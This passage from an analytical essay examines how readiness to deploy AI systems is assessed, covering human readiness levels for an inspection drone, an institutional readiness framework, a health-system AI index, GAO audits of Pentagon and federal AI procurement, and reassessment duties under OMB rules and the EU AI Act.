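| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines defined | A plan to show inspectors what the drone will do next |
| 3 | Requirements for human performance set | Inspectors must recognise a normal hover within two seconds |
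| 4 | Modelling, tests of single tasks and design comparisons completed | Inspectors try two tablet layouts with recorded video |
| 5 | Prototypes evaluated in simulations of parts of the job | Inspectors handle simulated approaches to a pillar |
| 6 | Design demonstrated in a realistic simulation or the actual environment | Inspectors complete whole simulated inspections |
| 7 | Design tested in operation with representative users | Contract inspectors fly the drone at a working bridge |
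| 8 | Completed system tested and approved with representative users | They carry out trial jobs with the finished product |
| 9 | System used successfully, with monitoring of how people perform | The firm tracks takeovers and missed alerts on customers' jobs |

Assessors rate both the HRL and the TRL and compare them. Suppose the firm's engineers fly a prototype at a bridge that is open to traffic, which earns TRL 7. If contract inspectors have only tried the tablet layouts, the HRL is 4. The firm has then tested the machine much further than it has tested how people use it, and more flights by its engineers won't close that gap. As with TRLs alone, the size of the gap has no fixed meaning.

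HRLs also account for a change of users, which Lavin and colleagues' readiness levels for machine learning do not. An HRL of 7 requires representative users, so if contract inspectors replace the firm's test pilots, the pilots' flights no longer support that rating.

Choosing representative users is difficult, however. The Therac-25's fatal error appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly, which took practice. A trial with newly trained operators on the real machine might have met the definition of level 7 without triggering the fault. A new product has no practised users yet, so the monitoring at level 9 is needed to find such errors.

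### Two school projects that stalled

An organisation may be unable to run an AI system even if the system suits its users. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes a framework for judging whether a public institution is ready for a particular AI system. The paper distinguishes this framework from surveys of general AI maturity, because a ministry may be good at adopting AI but lack the staff to act on one tool's results. The table applies the framework's five dimensions to a hypothetical county road department that buys the lighter drone.

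| Dimension | What reviewers check | Possible gap at the road department |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Approvals, training, timing and fit with daily work | Nobody has authority to close the lane under the drone |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Whether data represent the people or things concerned, and who may use them | The county has no images of its older steel bridges |
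| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system and act on its output | One engineer checks every crack the drone reports |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | A grant pays for the drone but not for its upkeep |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Legal basis, privacy, consent and ways to contest a result | The county has no rule on filming nearby homes |

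If the drone reports 600 possible cracks a month and the engineer spends 15 minutes on each, she needs 150 hours, nearly her whole working month. A more sensitive model would report more cracks and create a backlog, so improving a model can make an institution less ready to use it.

Legara and colleagues have reviewers decide whether each gap should stop the deployment, limit its scope or only be monitored, rather than calculating a score. The reviewers then place the system at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. They might prohibit all flights near homes because the road department has no rule on filming, but still allow a limited pilot on a few bridges despite the shortage of engineers.

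The framework's evidence comes from two anonymised projects in a large national school system. One developed a tool that estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team visited a school and began developing a model within two months. Expanding data collection to other schools took more than six additional months, because the team had to arrange approval and access at many sites. It also had to establish a legal basis for sharing health-related data before it could collect a representative set of photographs. About a dozen schools have used the tool.

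The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. It replaced a project that failed for lack of data, and it is now in a limited pilot. Before any wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. They also wanted safeguards against stigmatising labels.

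These cases make the five dimensions plausible but can't test them, because Legara and colleagues derived the dimensions from the same two projects. They also call each dimension independently necessary for success, but nobody can check that without projects that expanded successfully. They acknowledge that the cases don't validate the theory.

Delaying the tool may be the right decision if a school has nobody who can help a child with a high risk score. A study of the framework would need to distinguish delays that protected children from those that only denied them a useful tool.

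### One number for a health system

Other organisations do want a score. Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index*, published in March 2026 by a health non-profit affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, rates an AI system's readiness for use in a health system from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 is enough for a small pilot, 0.50 for a limited rollout and 0.75 for full use. In outline, the index is

(preparedness × safety × affordability) / friction.

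It has eight factors. Purpose, people, process and performance make up preparedness. Protection (security and privacy) and reliability make up safety. Economics determines affordability, and friction is the difficulty of fitting the system into existing technology and work.

To illustrate purpose, Jhpiego describes a district that finds 65% of its tuberculosis cases, against a national target of 90%, and wants X-ray software to speed up diagnosis. For performance, the index requires independent validation with local data. This is sensible, since Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in an outside evaluation at Michigan than in the company's own.

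The index uses a geometric average, which multiplies the factors and takes a root, so one weak factor lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. A hospital that scored 0.9 on purpose, process and performance but 0.2 on people, because almost nobody there could use the tool, would have an ordinary average of 0.73 and a geometric average of 0.62. A second hospital that scored 0.62 on all four factors would get the same overall score. The first would need to train its staff and the second would need moderate improvements everywhere, but a ministry that saw only the overall score couldn't tell them apart.

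Greater affordability can hide a problem in the same way. If preparedness is 0.8, safety 0.9 and friction 1, an affordability of 0.65 gives an index of 0.47, just too low for a limited rollout. A price cut that raises affordability to 0.75 raises the index to 0.54. The higher score makes sense to a funder, since a hospital will eventually abandon a tool it can't afford, but the price cut doesn't make the software safer for patients.

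Safety gates prevent some of these trade-offs. A system must meet a safety minimum for each stage of deployment, so low cost can't compensate for poor data protection. But missed diagnoses count mainly as poor performance, which is part of preparedness, and a hospital can partly offset them with a clear purpose and well-documented procedures. Separate minimums for each factor would prevent this. The staging decisions of Legara and colleagues would too, although two teams using their approach might reach different decisions on the same facts.

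Jhpiego says the index has not yet been empirically validated, so nobody knows yet whether systems that score 0.75 cause fewer problems than those that score 0.50. The index's central premise, that most health AI projects fail because organisations are unprepared, also needs better evidence. Jhpiego cites an estimate that 90–95% of AI pilots never reach full use, but the estimate doesn't cover the reasons, and some pilots may have stopped because the software wasn't good enough.

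### Ten military AI projects

Audits can check what organisations have actually done. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The deputy secretary of defense set out the policy's six tenets in a 2021 memorandum.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report these answers:

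| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified risks, and 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, and 3 did not know |
| Project requirements | 4 said they were not aligned with the tenets |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The first answer doesn't show how serious the identified risks were or whether anyone reduced them. The four teams that had found no risks may deserve more concern than the six that had, because identifying risks is part of a hazard analysis. But those four might also have been at an early stage or had systems that posed little risk.

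The answers about monitoring are ambiguous too. An official who doesn't know may work on a project with no monitoring plan, or may not have seen the plan. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were in early stages. The seven officials who expected monitoring were making a prediction, and their projects could still run out of staff or money for it. Czyz also explained that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal department instruction, so an official who reports a departure from them isn't necessarily admitting to breaking a rule.

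GAO warns that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. By February 2026, officials had counted 378 uses of AI and thought the real total was probably higher. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effect of the January 2026 strategy directing the department to adopt AI faster.

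The findings about the Pentagon's Responsible AI office don't depend on the sample. According to Military Times, the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. The council where the department's components coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during those months. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

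Empty positions can directly affect a project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article without a named author, relays a Marine Corps response that tools for the policy weren't available in classified settings, and an Air Force complaint that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. These are isolated comments, but both describe staff expected to assess a system without the means to do it.

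### From procedures to outcomes

Survey results also depend on what counts as having a procedure. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports that 27% of agencies had approved frameworks for governing AI, based on a survey of the department's IT leaders. In GAO's survey, nine of ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Both results could be accurate, because "approved" is much stricter than "begun" and the surveys asked different people about different things. MeriTalk's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, which makes its percentage harder to interpret.

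Testing whether a procedure prevents harm requires counting the harm, and operators that monitor more closely tend to find more of it. Suppose two hospitals use the same sepsis model, and it misses 40 cases at each in a year. One hospital reviews its records and finds 30 of the missed cases. The other waits for complaints and finds five. The first hospital appears to have six times as many failures, although its patients fared no worse. A fair comparison needs outside investigators to search both hospitals' records in the same way.

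Surveys are still useful for finding missing procedures. If nobody has the authority to turn a system off, investigators don't need a year of outcomes to recognize this as a weakness. It is much less reliable to infer that an operator is ready because procedures are in place, since Waymo had reviews of its readiness for incidents before the San Francisco power cut.

### Thirteen purchases and their lessons

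Agencies often buy AI systems from companies, so what they can test may depend on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce.

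All five agencies had difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation, one of six problem areas GAO identified. The others included access to experts, rights to data, and deciding what to require in a contract. The finding shows that difficulty with testing and evaluation is common, but not how many of the 13 systems were inadequately tested. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the government as a whole.

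Some agencies tested products before committing to them. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, GSA staff tested the reliability of several AI products before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, the agency's platform for using AI models. An agency that finds a fault before signing can choose another product, but afterward it may have to pay for a correction or accept the fault.

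A contract can also make a working model less useful. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded a contract without obtaining the data rights it needed, so its staff couldn't share some of a model's geographical results with federal and state partners. Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't have revealed this problem, but tracing its results to the people who needed them would have.

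Other agencies could avoid the same mistake if they heard about it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, wants them to share what they learn through an online repository built by GSA. GAO examined purchases at four agencies, including GSA, and officials at all four said they weren't prepared to share lessons this way because their policies didn't require them to collect any. GAO recommended that the agencies change those policies, and all four agreed.

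A list of purchasing mistakes can suggest clauses for the next contract. Like accident reports, though, it covers only failures. To learn whether early testing leads to fewer of them, agencies would also have to record the purchases that went well.

### When a new use requires a new assessment

An agency might approve a system for one purpose and later use it for another. US federal rules address this through a category called high-impact AI. According to GAO's summary of OMB's definition, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights or safety. OMB's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, with tests that reflect expected real-world results. Agencies must also assess its likely impact, train its operators and monitor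 it in use.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop any AI use that doesn't comply unless a senior AI official grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so its testing rule probably doesn't apply to many military projects like those in GAO's survey.

The definition of high-impact AI depends on how a system is used, so a system can become high-impact without any change to its software. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarise files, and caseworkers still read the originals. If the caseworkers later become too busy and start refusing claims mainly on the basis of the summaries, the model then needs the tests for high-impact AI. The office may not notice, because the change came from staff habits rather than a formal decision.

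The European Union's AI Act similarly classifies many systems by their purpose. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, can take on the legal duties of the system's provider. Those duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and showing that the system meets the Act's requirements before use. A high-risk system that has passed this assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". This means either a change to the assessed purpose or a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects whether the system complies.

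Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, and update that assessment when relevant facts change.

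These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

Neither the US nor the EU rules reliably require a new assessment when only a system's surroundings change. A European hospital that adopted a sepsis model already used at another hospital would be using it for the same purpose. It would have to follow the instructions and monitor the results, but it wouldn't automatically have to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients first, even though the Epic studies found that accuracy and suitable alert thresholds varied between hospitals. Fitting a new lens to a high-risk inspection drone could count as a substantial modification,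 but only if the lens affected compliance, so whoever fitted it would first have to recognise that it could affect compliance.
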